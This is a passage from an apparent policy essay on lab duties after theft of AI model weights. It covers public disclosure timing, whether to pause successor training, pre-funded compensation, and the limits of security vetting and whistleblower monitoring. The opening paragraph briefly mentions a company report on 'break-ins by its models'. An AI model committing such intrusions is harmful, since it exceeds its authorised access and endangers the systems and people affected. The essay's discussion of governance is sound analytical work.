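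The lab should normally tell the public about the theft within a few weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the company's first public report on break-ins by its models to 30 July, a week after it started looking for them. A theft by spies takes longer to establish, and a mistaken announcement could needlessly speed up the race between countries. The lab should therefore want stronger evidence for a public statement than for a confidential warning. Legal deadlines may leave it less choice, especially if it is publicly listed and must inform its investors.

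The hardest decision is whether to keep training the successor. The lab should immediately stop training on any system the intruder may still be using, because the intruder could steal every copy of the new model saved there. Some managers will then want to go faster, since the thief now has the old model and the new one is the lab's only lead. Others will say that the thief may take the new one too.

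The rule from the self-defeat argument gives a rough answer. Suppose the successor would put the lab five months ahead of the thief, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the thief still has a way in and would steal it. Going ahead then gives an average lead of 2.5 months. If a pause of w months would remove the risk completely, the lead would be 5 − w months, so pausing is better if it takes less than 2.5 months. If the pause would only cut the risk to 20 per cent, the average lead would be 0.8 × (5 − w) months, so pausing is better if it takes less than about 1.9 months.

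The rule accounts only for the lead. If the successor could automate AI research or give a thief lasting access to power grids, its theft would do far more harm than losing a few months. In that case, the lab should stay stopped until it has found how the thief got in, closed that route and had outsiders test the repair. It should write down these conditions before any theft, because afterwards its investors and perhaps its government will press it to hurry.

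### Repairing the harm

If a thief uses the model to hurt people, the lab should help them without waiting for a court order. It can give technical help immediately, such as by letting victims use its models for free and sending engineers to remove intruders from a hospital's network. Compensating victims is harder, because they may never learn that a stolen model played a part, and the total damage may exceed what the lab could pay.

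A fund that pays out when a theft is confirmed would avoid the need to trace each injury. Some earthquake insurance already works this way, paying a fixed sum after a quake of a certain strength, and the owner doesn't have to prove what the damage cost. A lab could put, say, $500 million into an independent fund before training a model it couldn't secure. After a theft, the trustees would use the money to protect likely targets and help known victims.

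The lab would have to pay in advance, and someone else would have to decide whether a theft had happened. If the lab paid only after confirming a theft itself, it would have a $500 million incentive not to investigate thoroughly.

Labs have done less about compensation than about their other duties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has sections on safety recommendations, roadmaps, Risk Reports and governance, but none on compensation. The main danger of a compensation fund is that managers would treat paying into it as buying permission to be lax about security, as some parents do when a nursery starts to fine them for collecting their children late. Paying into the fund should therefore not reduce what a lab must do to secure the model.

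### What security does not justify

Labs have recruited people with experience of catching spies. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* that OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and that its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

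People hired from intelligence agencies know how states recruit and pressure employees, which few engineers do. Hiring them shows that the labs take espionage seriously, but not that their defences work. Some of Anthropic's hires from these agencies watch its own staff, which makes it more urgent to decide what a lab may do to its employees in the name of security.

A lab should not treat people as suspects because of their nationality. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, 300 of them from a rival country, and three employees are spies, two from that country and one from elsewhere. A lab that suspected all 300 would be wrong about 298 and miss the third spy, even though an employee from that country is 18 times as likely to be a spy as one from elsewhere. At Los Alamos, two of the known Soviet spies, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were born in New York.

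Suspicion can also drive talented people to a rival. Tsien Hsue-shen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 because officials thought he was a communist. The United States let him go to China in 1955, and he later led its missile programme.

Defenders of stricter vetting can rightly answer that a government finds it easier to threaten people whose parents live within its reach, and a lab may take this into account. It can ask every employee the same questions about relatives, debts and other sources of pressure, and offer help to anyone a foreign state approaches. It can also rely mainly on controls that apply to everybody, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Anthropic recommends that the strictest controls in the industry bind even a company's chief executive.

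Security is also a poor reason to keep independent reviewers out. A lab may keep secret how a defence works, but it should tell the reviewers if that defence has failed. When Anthropic's policy requires an external review, the company promises to withhold information from the reviewers only where necessary to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. A lab that fears leaks can choose careful reviewers, have them read the documents on its premises and require them to keep technical details confidential, while leaving them free to publish their conclusions.

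It is harder for outsiders to check how a lab treats internal critics, because a company can nearly always find another reason to fire them. Aschenbrenner said in a 2024 interview that OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies, and later fired him over an alleged leak. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his firing. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and a similar dispute at any lab would discourage employees from reporting the next weakness.

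Anthropic's written rules on reporting safety problems are good. Staff can report suspected breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the officer in charge of the policy. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But if it completes its central records of AI development work and uses AI to search them for suspicious insiders, it will soon be better able to find out who complained. A lab that keeps such records should forbid using them to identify people who have reported a safety problem, and should let someone outside the security team check who has searched the records.
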